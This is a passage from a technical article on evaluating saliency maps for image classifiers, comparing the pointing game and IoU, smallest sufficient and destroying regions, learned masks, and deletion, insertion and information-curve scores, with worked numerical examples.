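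A miss does not prove that the classifier uses a shortcut, though. Somani and Prasad mention that maps for bird photographs sometimes highlight a perch or foliage, and that Score-CAM, a variant of CAM, sometimes highlights the darkened edges of a photograph. They suggest that the classifier may rely on perches and foliage that accompany certain species. That is plausible, but the maps might instead be wrong, and finding out which is true requires a separate test of the classifier.

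*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) proposes such a combination. Alongside the pointing game, it uses an "Alteration Game", which checks only whether a map finds regions that matter to the classifier, whether or not they match human intuition. Running both can reveal a classifier that recognises a class effectively but in a counterintuitive way. With a deletion check as the second test, the combinations for a single photograph are as follows:

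| Position of the map's mark | Deleting the marked region lowers the score | Deleting it does not lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | The classifier relies on that part of the object | The map is plausible but fails the check, as with the truck's bumper |
| Off the object | The classifier relies on context, as with the spoon | The map is neither plausible nor supported by the check |

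The pointing game alone can only distinguish between the rows, because it counts both entries in the top row as hits and both in the bottom row as misses.

### Whether alignment counts as fidelity

Researchers still disagree about how to classify these tests. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, define fidelity as how faithfully an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. According to the survey, fidelity can be measured by intervening on the image, as in tests that delete or insert pixels, or by checking spatial alignment with ground-truth masks, as in the pointing game and IoU.

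This classification depends on premise 2. A mask records where the object is, and alignment with it reflects the model's behaviour only if the model uses the object. Suppose a developer retrains a bear classifier until it relies on snow. The faithful map for a given photograph would move from the bear to the snow, but the annotated mask would stay where it was. Because the mask is the same for every classifier, alignment with it can't by itself show whether a map reflects a particular one. When Wan and colleagues compare 12 variants of CAM on bird photographs, they measure fidelity by the drop in the model's confidence after they set the most important pixels to zero, and don't depend on alignment.

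Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) list localisation metrics separately from faithfulness metrics in their taxonomy, and say the main limitation of the pointing game and IoU is that they conflate plausibility with faithfulness. They point out that a map can have a perfect IoU and still be unfaithful if the model relies on features outside the box while the map follows the human annotation. Somani and Prasad make the same distinction in the context of segmentation, treating faithfulness to the decision and complete coverage of the object as different goals.

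Fong's thesis offers a criterion for what a test of fidelity needs. She prefers falsifiable explanations, which make predictions that an experiment could contradict. A learned deletion mask, for example, implies that removing a certain region will destroy the classification, which anyone can check by removing it. Many methods that pass a signal backward through the layers make no such prediction, and Fong argues that it is often unclear what a highlighted region in their maps means. A clear definition alone isn't enough, as the gradient of the linear classifier shows.

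On this criterion, Fong thinks deletion properly accounts for fidelity. She also warns that deletion tests can favour maps made of scattered pixels, and methods that build their maps by the same step-by-step deletion that the test uses. She calls another group of checks, such as randomising the network's weights and seeing whether the map changes, "unit tests". They can expose a defect in a method, but passing them does not show that its maps are good. Fong has a stake in this because she helped to invent the learned mask, which does comparatively badly at pointing, but the dumbbell example does not depend on how well her method performs.

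### When a box test is informative

Box tests have practical advantages. Annotated boxes already exist for large collections such as ImageNet, and scoring a finished map takes no further runs of the network, while deletion tests need at least one extra run for every edited image. Box tests are also easy to reproduce with public software. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, for example, took its pointing game from TorchRay, a public package that Fong developed with Facebook Research.

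Bounding-box tests also work on unedited photographs. Deletion requires a removal operator, which is a rule for what replaces the deleted pixels, and the result can depend on that rule. Sarpong and Commey list strong dependence on the replacement as the main limitation of deletion and insertion scores. A pointing score avoids this problem because the tester doesn't add an unnatural patch of grey or blur that the network might respond to.

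Some applications only need to find the object. Somani and Prasad argue that we should judge explanations according to their use. Segmentation needs stable maps that cover the object, while auditing a classifier may need only a test of sensitivity or deletion. Their own system combines maps from several methods and uses the strongest and weakest points to mark object and background for SAM2. The resulting outlines reach a mean IoU of 78.4 per cent on Pascal VOC, against 79.4 per cent for a network trained on full annotations. They attribute this result more to SAM2's ability to correct the maps than to the maps themselves. For this use, IoU is the right score, and it does not matter if the map covers parts of the object that the classifier does not rely on.

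A pointing score can also help tune a single method. *Ablation Path Saliency* treats it as a somewhat more representative way to compare settings than looking at individual pictures. It cautions that the best-scoring settings are not necessarily the best for attribution, and calls them a reasonable starting point. Even this use is risky, because a setting that pulls maps towards the object will raise the score even on photographs where the classifier uses the background.

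A very low score is some evidence that a map is unfaithful. In the simple model above, a perfectly faithful map scores p. The gradient map's pointing score on COCO was 36.40 per cent, so if it were perfectly faithful, the classifier would rely on the target object in only about a third of the trials. This would be surprising if, as Vedaldi reports, foreground evidence is usually sufficient. Some of the misses are therefore probably errors in the map, although the score doesn't show which ones.

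The test is much more informative if the tester first shows, without using the map, that the classifier relies on the object. The tester can remove the background from each photograph and confirm that the target score stays high, then remove the object instead and confirm that the score falls sharply. Alternatively, the tester can use a model built so that it must rely on a known region. In photographs that pass such a check, p is close to 1 and the pointing score is close to a, the map's hit rate when the classifier uses the object. A miss is then evidence against the map, but a hit is weaker evidence in its favor, because a method that outlines objects well but ignores the chosen class could score just as highly. Checking reliance by removing the object or the background also requires a removal operator, which the box test had avoided.

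## The smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region

When Fong and Vedaldi blurred the truck's bumper, they tested a region that an existing map had marked. To learn their own mask, they play a "deletion game", searching for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. In their matching "preservation game", they search for the smallest region that keeps the target score up when the rest of the image is removed. Dabkowski and Gal, working at the same time, named the two results. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one.

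### Exact definitions

Both definitions presuppose a fixed removal operator and a fixed threshold. Divide the image into cells, which may be single pixels or larger squares, and let N be the set of all cells. For any set of cells S, let x_S be the image in which the cells in S keep their original content and the removal operator has replaced all the others. Let f be the target score and t the lowest score that counts as confident. Then:

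- S is sufficient if f(x_S) ≥ t.
- D is destroying if f(x_(N∖D)) < t, where N∖D means every cell outside D.

The smallest sufficient region is the sufficient set with the fewest cells, and the smallest destroying region is the destroying set with the fewest cells. These definitions are useful only if the whole photograph scores at least t and the fully replaced photograph scores below t. Kelly and Chockler (2025) point out in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* that the sufficient region is empty if a classifier gives a blank image the same label as the photograph.

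The size of the region can depend heavily on the threshold for sufficiency. Kelly and Chockler call a region sufficient if the classifier still ranks the original class first. For one photograph of a washbasin, ResNet-50 gave that class a probability of 0.60 on the full image and 0.04 on the sufficient region, still the highest of any class. Shitole, Fuxin and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, require at least 90 per cent of the full image's probability, which would be 0.54 for this photograph.

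### Two seals and a pair of scissors

Dabkowski and Gal use a photograph of seals to show that the two regions can differ. The smallest sufficient region is tiny and shows only one seal, including parts of its face and whiskers, yet the classifier is more than 90 per cent confident. The smallest destroying region is much larger, because deleting it has to remove all the evidence for seals.

Suppose the photograph contains exactly two seals and either is enough for the label. Keeping one seal preserves the prediction, so the smallest sufficient region is one seal. Removing one seal leaves the other, so the smallest destroying region is both. Now take a classifier that answers "scissors" only if it sees both the blades and the handles. The sizes are reversed:

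| What the classifier needs | Smallest sufficient region | Smallest destroying region |
|---|---|---|
| Either seal | One seal | Both seals |
| Both the blades and the handles | Blades and handles | Whichever of the two is smaller |

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an abstract example like the scissors, in which features 2 and 3 are sufficient only together, but changing either one can alter the prediction.

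The two regions are easy to confuse. Fong and Vedaldi call several parts they found with the deletion game "minimally sufficient", including the spoon beside the chocolate sauce. Their blurring test showed that the score drops without the spoon. To show that the spoon is sufficient, they would have had to remove everything else and check that the network still classified the image as "chocolate sauce".

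### How the two kinds of region determine each other

The two kinds of region are exactly related if we treat the classifier as giving a yes-or-no answer (the score reaches t or it does not) and assume that it is monotone, meaning that restoring removed cells never turns a yes into a no. A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any cell is left out, and likewise for a destroying set.

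A set of cells is destroying exactly when it shares at least one cell with every sufficient set. If a set D shares no cell with some sufficient set S, then removing D leaves all of S visible. The other visible cells can't turn the yes into a no, so D is not destroying. Conversely, if D is not destroying, then the cells outside D form a sufficient set that shares no cell with D. The minimal destroying sets are therefore the minimal sets that share a cell with every minimal sufficient set. By the same argument, the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that share a cell with every minimal destroying set.

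For example, let a classifier answer "bicycle" if it sees the frame and at least one wheel:

- The minimal sufficient sets are {frame, front wheel} and {frame, rear wheel}.
- The minimal destroying sets are {frame} and {front wheel, rear wheel}.

The frame alone overlaps both sufficient sets, and so do the two wheels together. These are the destroying sets. To overlap both of them, we need the frame and either wheel, which gives back the sufficient sets.

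Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved the same relation for two kinds of logic-based explanation of classifiers in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing only their values can change the prediction. The explanations of each kind are the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every explanation of the other kind. The proof builds on Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

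In the logical version, sufficiency is monotonic. If a set of features guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take, so does any larger set that contains it. A removal operator tries only one replacement for the missing cells, so it does not guarantee this. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, call a set that preserves the prediction under one such replacement a "baseline sufficient reason".

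Real image classifiers are not monotone. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that was sufficient for ResNet-50 to answer "ladybug". When they added 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both numbers), the answer changed to "adolescent newt", although the network classifies the full photograph as a ladybug. Everything outside the enlarged set is therefore a destroying region, even though it doesn't overlap the original sufficient set. The relation above rules this out for a monotone classifier. For real networks the relation is an idealisation, so a tester has to check sufficiency and destruction separately.

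### More than one minimal region

A minimal set is not always the smallest. In the bicycle example, the two wheels form a minimal destroying set, but the frame alone is smaller if each part counts as one cell. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call the smallest sets cardinally minimal and the minimal ones subset-minimal, and note that every cardinally minimal set is also subset-minimal. Even the smallest set need not be unique, since the frame with either wheel is a smallest sufficient set.

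Shitole and colleagues measured how often this happens. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into a 7 by 7 grid and looked for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of a VGG network's original probability. About 80 per cent of the photographs had a sufficient group of 10 patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the image. Regions of that size taken from Grad-CAM maps were sufficient for only about half of the photographs.

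With their widest search, Shitole and colleagues found two or more sufficient groups with no patches in common in about 18 per cent of photographs. The figure rose to about 31 per cent when they let groups share one patch. They also report averages of 1.87 and 4.51 groups per photograph, which are too high to fit these percentages. The percentages seem more reliable, since *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) also reports about 30 per cent for a search of 5,000 photographs. The true share could be higher, because the search does not try every combination.

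Even this coarse grid has too many combinations of patches (2^49) to test, so Shitole and colleagues used a beam search. It starts from a few patches that an attribution map ranks highly, adds one patch at a time to each group, and keeps only the groups with the highest scores.

For a monotone classifier, a minimal region is easy to find. The tester can start with the whole image removed and restore one cell at a time, removing a cell again if the prediction comes back. The cells still missing at the end form a minimal destroying set, but which set the tester finds depends on the order in which cells are restored. With the bicycle, restoring the frame first leaves the two wheels as the destroying set, while restoring the wheels first leaves the frame.

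Finding the smallest region is much harder. For a single linear unit, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that one can rank the features by importance and check whether the top k are sufficient. For ReLU networks, Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even with one fixed replacement, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They also prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, where n is the number of features and ε is any positive number. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000. These are worst-case results, so a heuristic may still find good regions on ordinary photographs, but a published "smallest" region is normally only the smallest one the search found.

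### Learning a mask

Fong and Vedaldi avoid the combinatorial search by letting each pixel be partly removed. Their mask m gives every pixel a value between 0 (fully removed) and 1 (kept), and gradient descent adjusts these values to minimise

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Here x₀ is the original image, Φ(x₀; m) is the image after the removal operator applies the mask m, and f_c is the softmax probability of the target class c. The term ‖1 − m‖₁ sums 1 − m over all pixels to measure how much of the image is removed, and λ is the penalty for removing one pixel. The preservation game minimises λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m)), which penalises what the mask keeps and rewards a high probability of c. The full deletion objective also includes a smoothness penalty and small random shifts to discourage artefacts.

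This formula no longer contains the threshold t, and λ controls the size of the region instead. Suppose that removing 5 cells lowers a probability from 0.90 to 0.30, and removing 12 cells lowers it to 0.05. With λ = 0.02, the totals are 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 and 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29, so the larger region is chosen because its total is lower. With λ = 0.05, the totals are 0.55 and 0.65, so the smaller region is chosen, even though removing it leaves the class with a probability of 0.30, which may be too high to count as destroying the prediction.

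Dabkowski and Gal wanted one region that would be both sufficient and destroying. Their objective for a mask M, which is 1 on the region and 0 elsewhere, has four terms:

λ₁TV(M) + λ₂AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃ f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄

- TV(M), the total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so it penalises ragged masks.
- AV(M) is the average mask value, which measures the region's size.
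- −log f_c(Φ(X, M)) is small if the class is still probable when only the region of image X remains.
- f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M)) is the probability of the class after the region has gone. Raising it to a power below 1 keeps up the pressure when the probability is already low.

Dabkowski and Gal raise the remaining probability to the power 0.3, so 0.1 becomes 0.50 and 0.01 still gives 0.25. Without the exponent, the two values would differ by only 0.09. They describe Fong and Vedaldi's objective as similar to their own without the third term, which is for sufficiency.

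The weights printed in the paper are λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3. Taken literally, they barely penalize size. A mask that keeps the entire image is trivially both sufficient and destroying, and it adds only 0.001 to the loss for its area and nothing for its outline. Dabkowski and Gal show much tighter masks, so they probably scaled the terms differently in practice.

### Fixing the area

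Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object to adding such terms together at all. A class score, an area and a measure of smoothness have no common unit, so it is unclear what the best weighted sum means, or how to compare masks that came from different weights. They fix the area and optimise only the score:

m_a = the mask m that maximises Φ(m ⊗ x), subject to ‖m‖₁ = a|Ω| and m ∈ M

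In their notation, Φ is the network's output (they use the logit) and m ⊗ x is the image x with everything outside the mask blurred. |Ω| is the number of pixels, a is the fraction to keep, and M is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. They solve this for several areas and report the smallest one that reaches a chosen score Φ₀:

a* = min{a : Φ(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀}

They call the resulting mask extremal because no smaller mask reaches Φ₀. This restores the threshold and brings the method close to the definition of the smallest sufficient region. The same procedure finds a destroying region if it minimises the score with the mask's region blurred. A hybrid form maximises the score with only the region minus the score without it.

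Fong and colleagues hold the area constant during gradient descent by sorting the mask's values from low to high and comparing them with a list of zeros followed by the right number of ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. Take a mask of five pixels with sorted values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, and a target area of 40 per cent. The ideal list is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, so the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. This penalty also needs a weight. Fong and colleagues make it as large as the computation allows, so its exact value hardly affects the mask.

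In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping only the best 15 per cent of the image gives a higher logit than the whole image. Blurring the best 20 per cent lowers the logit about as far as blurring everything. Nearly the same region is therefore both sufficient and destroying, as one would expect of a photograph with little redundant evidence.

A mask smaller than the one reported might also work. Gradient descent may miss the best mask of a given size, and Fong and colleagues tried only six areas (5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent), so if they report 20 per cent, the true figure is probably between 10 and 20.

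They also tested whether the score rises steadily with the area up to a*, and found that it does for 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images. This is compatible with the ladybug example because the test is less strict than monotonicity. It compares the best masks of different sizes, and a larger mask need not contain a smaller one. If a* is 10 per cent, only one tested area lies below it, so the image passes automatically.

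### Sufficient regions in 2026

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, return to a weighted objective in a method called SEAMS, published in July 2026. They minimise

average of ‖g(A(x̃)) − g(x)‖² + λ_α α

where g(x) is the output to preserve on the original image x. This can be a class probability or one of the network's internal descriptions of the image. The edited image x̃ contains the original pixels inside the mask and, outside it, a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. A is a random change such as a crop or a rotation, and the average is over many such changes. The budget α is the mask's average value before any values above 1 are cut down to 1. The optimiser adjusts α together with the mask, while λ_α = 2 stays the same for every network and output.

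A squared difference penalises scores that are too high as well as too low. SEAMS is therefore designed to find a region that reproduces the original output, whereas the preservation game and extremal perturbations also allow a region that scores higher.

Trędowicz and colleagues compared a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of square patches, with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. When they repeated the search on one network from different random starts, the masks for the class probability had an average IoU of about 0.6. The average between the two networks was only 0.13. They conclude that the architectures rely on different evidence. Random variation in the search can't explain the gap, but redundancy might. For example, both networks might be able to recognise the animals from either of two seals in an image. If the search tended to settle on the left seal for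 one network and the right seal for the other, the masks would hardly overlap even though the networks responded to the same evidence.

They also caution that a mask is sufficient only in combination with the blurred and distorted material around it. Still, when they kept the mask's top 10 per cent of pixels and filled in the rest by interpolation instead, a larger vision transformer gave the target class an average probability of 74.2 per cent, against 56.4 per cent for the best of nine other methods.

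### What a smallest region leaves out

A region can fit its definition perfectly and still omit evidence that the classifier uses. If either of two seals is enough, a map of the smallest sufficient region marks only one. Shitole and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which three different regions each give a confident "goldfinch" on their own, and a map of any one of them would hide the other two. The smallest destroying region marks both seals, because the classifier could still use either one if it remained. With the scissors, however, it marks only the smallest part whose removal destroys the classification, perhaps the handles, and omits the blades although the classifier needs them just as much.

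One reply is to require a region to have both properties, as Dabkowski and Gal do. This works for the seals and the scissors, where the combined region contains both seals or both parts of the scissors. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) examines the combination in general. If adding features to a region never removes either property, some region has both. Its size is at least that of the larger of the two separate regions and less than the sum of their sizes.

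The combination still fails for the bicycle. The frame and the front wheel are sufficient together, and removing them destroys the prediction because only the rear wheel remains. No smaller region has both properties, so the map leaves the rear wheel blank, even though the classifier uses both wheels in the same way.

Collecting every minimal region gives a more complete reply. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. For a monotone classifier, the proof is short. Let i be a cell in a minimal sufficient set S. S is not sufficient without i, so removing i and every cell outside S destroys the prediction. These removed cells contain a minimal destroying set. That set must share a cell with S, and i is the only removed cell in S, so it contains i. The complete lists of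 minimal sufficient regions and minimal destroying regions therefore cover the same cells, and for the bicycle both lists include the frame and both wheels.

Nobody can list every sufficient region of a real photograph, but a partial list helps. Shitole and colleagues drew graphs showing several sufficient regions of one image and how the network's confidence fell as they deleted patches from each. They showed 100 participants two partly covered versions of a photograph and asked which would get the higher score. Participants who had the graphs were right significantly more often than those who had ordinary attribution maps.

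Redundancy also matters less if the tester uses a graded score and lets the region grow. Fong and colleagues report that as the area increases, evidence accumulates from several objects, such as several impalas in one photograph. The region can keep gaining evidence because a logit can keep rising after the class is already certain. With a yes-or-no score, there is no reason to add a second impala once the first is enough.

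Neither region is designed to show evidence against the class. In the washbasin photograph, Kelly and Chockler found a region that was both sufficient and destroying. The classifier gave the class a probability of 0.757 from this region alone, compared with 0.60 from the whole image, so the remaining pixels had been lowering the probability. Those pixels affect the output, but including them would not help preserve the prediction, and removing them would not help destroy it.

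The meaning of a destroying region also depends on which class the network predicts after the region is removed. When Kelly and Chockler removed the muzzle area from a photograph of a colobus monkey, the network classified the image as a guenon, another monkey. The network had used the muzzle to distinguish the two species. The features that led it to predict any monkey were still in the picture, and a map of the destroying region would leave them blank.

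A smallest region is therefore better evidence about what it contains than about what it omits. If the smallest destroying region in a photograph of a polar bear is a patch of snow, and the change in prediction is not an artifact of the removal operator, then the prediction depends on the snow. If the region is the bear's face, the prediction depends on the face but may also depend on the snow.

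## Scoring a map by how little must be deleted

Methods such as gradient saliency and Grad-CAM produce maps that rank the pixels of a photograph, though they don't search for a small region. A tester can take the highest-ranked pixels as a candidate region and remove either that region or everything else. If removing a small region destroys the prediction, or keeping only that region preserves it, the region contains something the classifier depends on. Researchers have based several scores on this idea, none of which requires an annotated box.

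### The smallest box that suppresses the class

Fong and Vedaldi used the idea to test whether their learned masks were minimal. For each photograph and each map, the procedure is as follows:

1. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.
2. Keep the pixels above a threshold and fit the tightest box around them. Repeat for thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
3. Blur the photograph inside each box and record GoogLeNet's softmax probability p for the target class.
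4. Normalise p, using the probability p₀ for the original photograph and p_b for a fully blurred one.
5. For a chosen amount of suppression, find the smallest box that achieves it.

The formula printed for step 4 is (p − p₀)/(p₀ − p_b). This equals 0 when the blur changes nothing and −1 when it does as much damage as blurring the whole image, so it can't be the probability-like score that the paper describes. The intended formula is almost certainly

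p′ = (p − p_b)/(p₀ − p_b)

which falls from 1 to 0 as the class disappears. Suppression of 90 per cent then means that p′ is at most 0.1. If p₀ is 0.90 and p_b is 0.02, p has to fall to 0.108 or lower. A value of p′ above 1 means that the blur raised the probability, as it did for the truck's bumper.

Suppose a map gives three boxes. The largest covers 40 per cent of the image and lowers p′ to 0.01, the next covers 22 per cent and lowers it to 0.08, and the smallest covers 10 per cent and lowers it to 0.30. The map's result is 22 per cent for suppression of 80 or 90 per cent, and 40 per cent for suppression of 95 or 99 per cent.

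In Fong and Vedaldi's comparison, their learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. Part of this lead may come from the shape of the maps. A single stray pixel in a corner stretches the box across the photograph, so a grainy gradient map can do badly even if most of its high values are in the right place. The learned mask has a smoothness penalty that discourages stray pixels.

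### The tightest crop that preserves the class

Dabkowski and Gal proposed a score based on the smallest sufficient region. The tester finds the tightest rectangle that contains the whole marked region, crops the photograph to it, enlarges the crop to the classifier's input size and runs the classifier. The score is

s(a, p) = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the crop's share of the image area and p is the probability of the requested class. Lower is better. A crop with an area of 0.25 and a probability of 0.9 scores −1.386 + 0.105 = −1.28. The floor of 0.05 prevents very small crops from producing unstable scores.

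They crop the image, instead of masking it, because an irregular mask can itself change the prediction. A rectangle has only four adjustable edges, which leaves much less room for this. The averages for GoogLeNet on ImageNet were as follows:

| Region | Crop score |
|---|---|
| Annotated boxes | 0.284 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | 0.318 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 0.451 |
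| Centred box covering half the image | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 1.366 |

The averages are positive because photographs that GoogLeNet gets wrong add a lot to them. A probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, while shrinking the crop from the whole image to the 5 per cent minimum subtracts only 3.0.

The centred box shows how much a map can gain from area alone. It scores 0.721 better than the whole image, and 0.693 of that is log 2, the automatic reward for halving the area. The remaining 0.028 comes from a slightly better prediction. Annotated boxes have the best score, although the annotators knew nothing about GoogLeNet. Dabkowski and Gal's network scores close to the boxes, which they take as a sign that its maps are about as interpretable. The close score is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, since a method that only outlined the object would do just as well.

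The formula can also give a smaller crop a better score even when the classifier is much less confident. A crop with an area of 0.05 and a probability of 0.2 scores −1.39, which is better than the −1.28 of the confident crop above. By most standards the smaller crop isn't sufficient, because the classifier is no longer confident.

Enlarging the crop also magnifies the object. A crop with a quarter of the photograph's area and the same proportions doubles in width and height, and one with 5 per cent of the area is magnified about 4.5 times. A small object may be easier to recognise at the larger size, in which case the score reflects the classifier's response to a larger object than the one in the photograph. Dabkowski and Gal also ignore the crop's aspect ratio, which distorts long thin crops, though they report that this works well in practice.

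Finally, the crop score tests only sufficiency. In a photograph of two seals, a crop of one can score very well, but the score doesn't measure whether the classifier would still predict "seal" with that region removed.

### Curves for a whole ranking

A deletion curve uses the map's full ranking of pixels, while the box and the crop each reduce the map to a rectangle. The tester removes a few pixels at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the target score against the share of the image removed.

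Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced region perturbation, which extends pixel flipping to colour photographs. The inventors of LRP had used pixel flipping on black-and-white images. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes how to turn the results into one number, the area between the original score and the curve of scores after each removal. This area is large if the score falls early.

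Samek and colleagues compared LRP, gradient maps and the DeConvNet on three large photograph collections, including ImageNet, and LRP scored best. All five researchers had helped to invent LRP. However, LRP doesn't use the test to compute its maps, so direct optimisation of the score can't explain the result.

The most widely used versions today come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Its deletion score is the area under the deletion curve, so lower is better. Its insertion score is the area under the curve produced by starting from a blank image and restoring pixels in the map's ranked order, so higher is better.

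Suppose a photograph is divided into four equal patches showing a dog's face, its body, some grass and some sky, and the target score is the probability of "dog". A good map ranks the patches in that order, from most to least important, and a bad map ranks them in reverse.

| Patches removed | Score with the good ranking | Score with the bad ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
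| 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.225 for the good ranking and 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0) = 0.70 for the bad one. The areas between these curves and the flat line at 0.90 are 0.675 and 0.20, so the good ranking also scores better under region perturbation.

The same table gives the insertion scores if the tester uses the same replacement for missing patches. Restoring the face, then the body, then the grass and then the sky produces the same edited images as deleting in the bad order, but in reverse. The good ranking therefore has an insertion score of 0.70 and the bad one 0.225. In general, a ranking's insertion score equals the deletion score of the reversed ranking. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion,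 so this equality need not hold for their scores.

These curves also show the size of the destroying region, as described in the previous section, that each ranking produces. If the tester counts any score below 0.5 as a destroyed prediction, removing one patch is enough under the good ranking, but all four must be removed under the bad one. Under any ranking, the tester has to remove at least as many patches as the smallest destroying region contains. Deletion and insertion can also give conflicting results for a map that leaves evidence out. If either of two seals is enough for the label, a map that ranks one first and the other last can have a nearly perfect insertion curve, but its deletion curve stays high until the second seal is removed.

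### Why the first steps dominate

An early fall in the target score reduces the deletion area more than a late one, because it lowers the score over more steps. If the score falls by 0.5 after the tester has removed 1 per cent of the image, the area shrinks by about 0.5. The same fall at 80 per cent shrinks it by only 0.1. The deletion score therefore depends mainly on how much removing the first few pixels lowers the target score, and the insertion score on how much restoring the first few raises it.

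*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) treats deletion as a more relevant score than insertion because users usually want to know about the original photograph. The early steps of deletion use images close to that photograph, while the early steps of insertion use images that are almost empty.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for the same reason and adds that each score favours a different kind of map. It computed maps for 1,000 ImageNet images on grids of different sizes. Finer grids gave sharper maps, which did better on deletion because removing very few pixels can damage the prediction. Coarser grids gave more spread-out maps, which did better on insertion because they restore more of the surrounding evidence to a black image. The coarseness of a map can therefore change its score even if the method and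 the classifier stay the same.

One response is to stop the curve early. *Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026), which proposes new variants of LRP, measures the area over only the first 5 and 20 per cent of pixels. In tests of a vision transformer on 565 ImageNet images, the paper's own method agreed best with the objects' outlines, but AttnLRP, an existing version of LRP for transformers, had the lower deletion area over the first 20 per cent (6.43 against 7.48). The gap narrowed to 6.43 against 6.78 when the researchers chose their method's settings for deletion instead of localisation. Tuning for each measure separately and reporting both results is good practice, because a single configuration would have hidden this trade-off.

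*REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) adapted six removal-based methods to video, where a region can extend across several frames, and ranked them partly by deletion and insertion scores. The best was a version of LIME, which hides random sets of regions and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses.

### Measuring information instead of area

Counting pixels treats every pixel as equally informative. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a few pixels along an object's edges can reveal more than the same number inside a patch of fur. With the same number of pixels, a grainy map can trace the whole outline of a cat, while a map with solid regions covers only one part of the cat. *XRAI* therefore plots the classifier's performance against an estimate of how much information the image contains.

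Their test starts from a blurred photograph and restores the pixels that the map ranks highest. At each step, the tester saves the image in a lossless compressed format and divides its file size by that of the original photograph. This ratio goes on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows either the classifier's accuracy (an accuracy information curve) or the class's probability as a share of its original value (a softmax information curve). Higher areas are better under both curves. The results for ResNet-50 and Inception, another convolutional network, include two baselines that ignore the classifier, an edge detector and a random map:

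| Map | Softmax, ResNet-50 | Softmax, Inception | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.532 | 0.543 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.552 | 0.514 |
| Random | 0.445 | 0.278 | 0.473 | 0.401 |
| Gradient × input | 0.315 | 0.298 | 0.392 | 0.409 |

XRAI, the paper's own method, divides the photograph into segments and adds up integrated gradients within each one, so its maps consist of solid regions. Kapishnikov and colleagues state that it outperforms all the other methods, but Grad-CAM has the higher softmax score on ResNet-50, and two of XRAI's three leads are 0.003 or less. Both methods mark solid regions, and their lead over the remaining methods is clearer than the difference between them.

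That gap may exist because solid regions contain the evidence the classifier uses, or because the change of axis favoured them, since it was meant to stop penalising connected regions. We can't tell from the baselines which explanation is right, but they show how weak some maps are. The random map beats gradient × input on both ResNet-50 measures, and the edge detector beats the plain gradient on one of them.

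As validation, Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that their scores agree with the visual quality of the maps and with localisation scores on outlined objects. This agreement would be reassuring if the scores were meant to measure plausibility, but a faithfulness score should disagree with both whenever the classifier relies on something other than the object.

### Winning a test by optimising it

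The learned mask had an advantage in the minimality test because Fong and Vedaldi had optimised it for almost the same measure that the test used. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps are not optimised for this measure.

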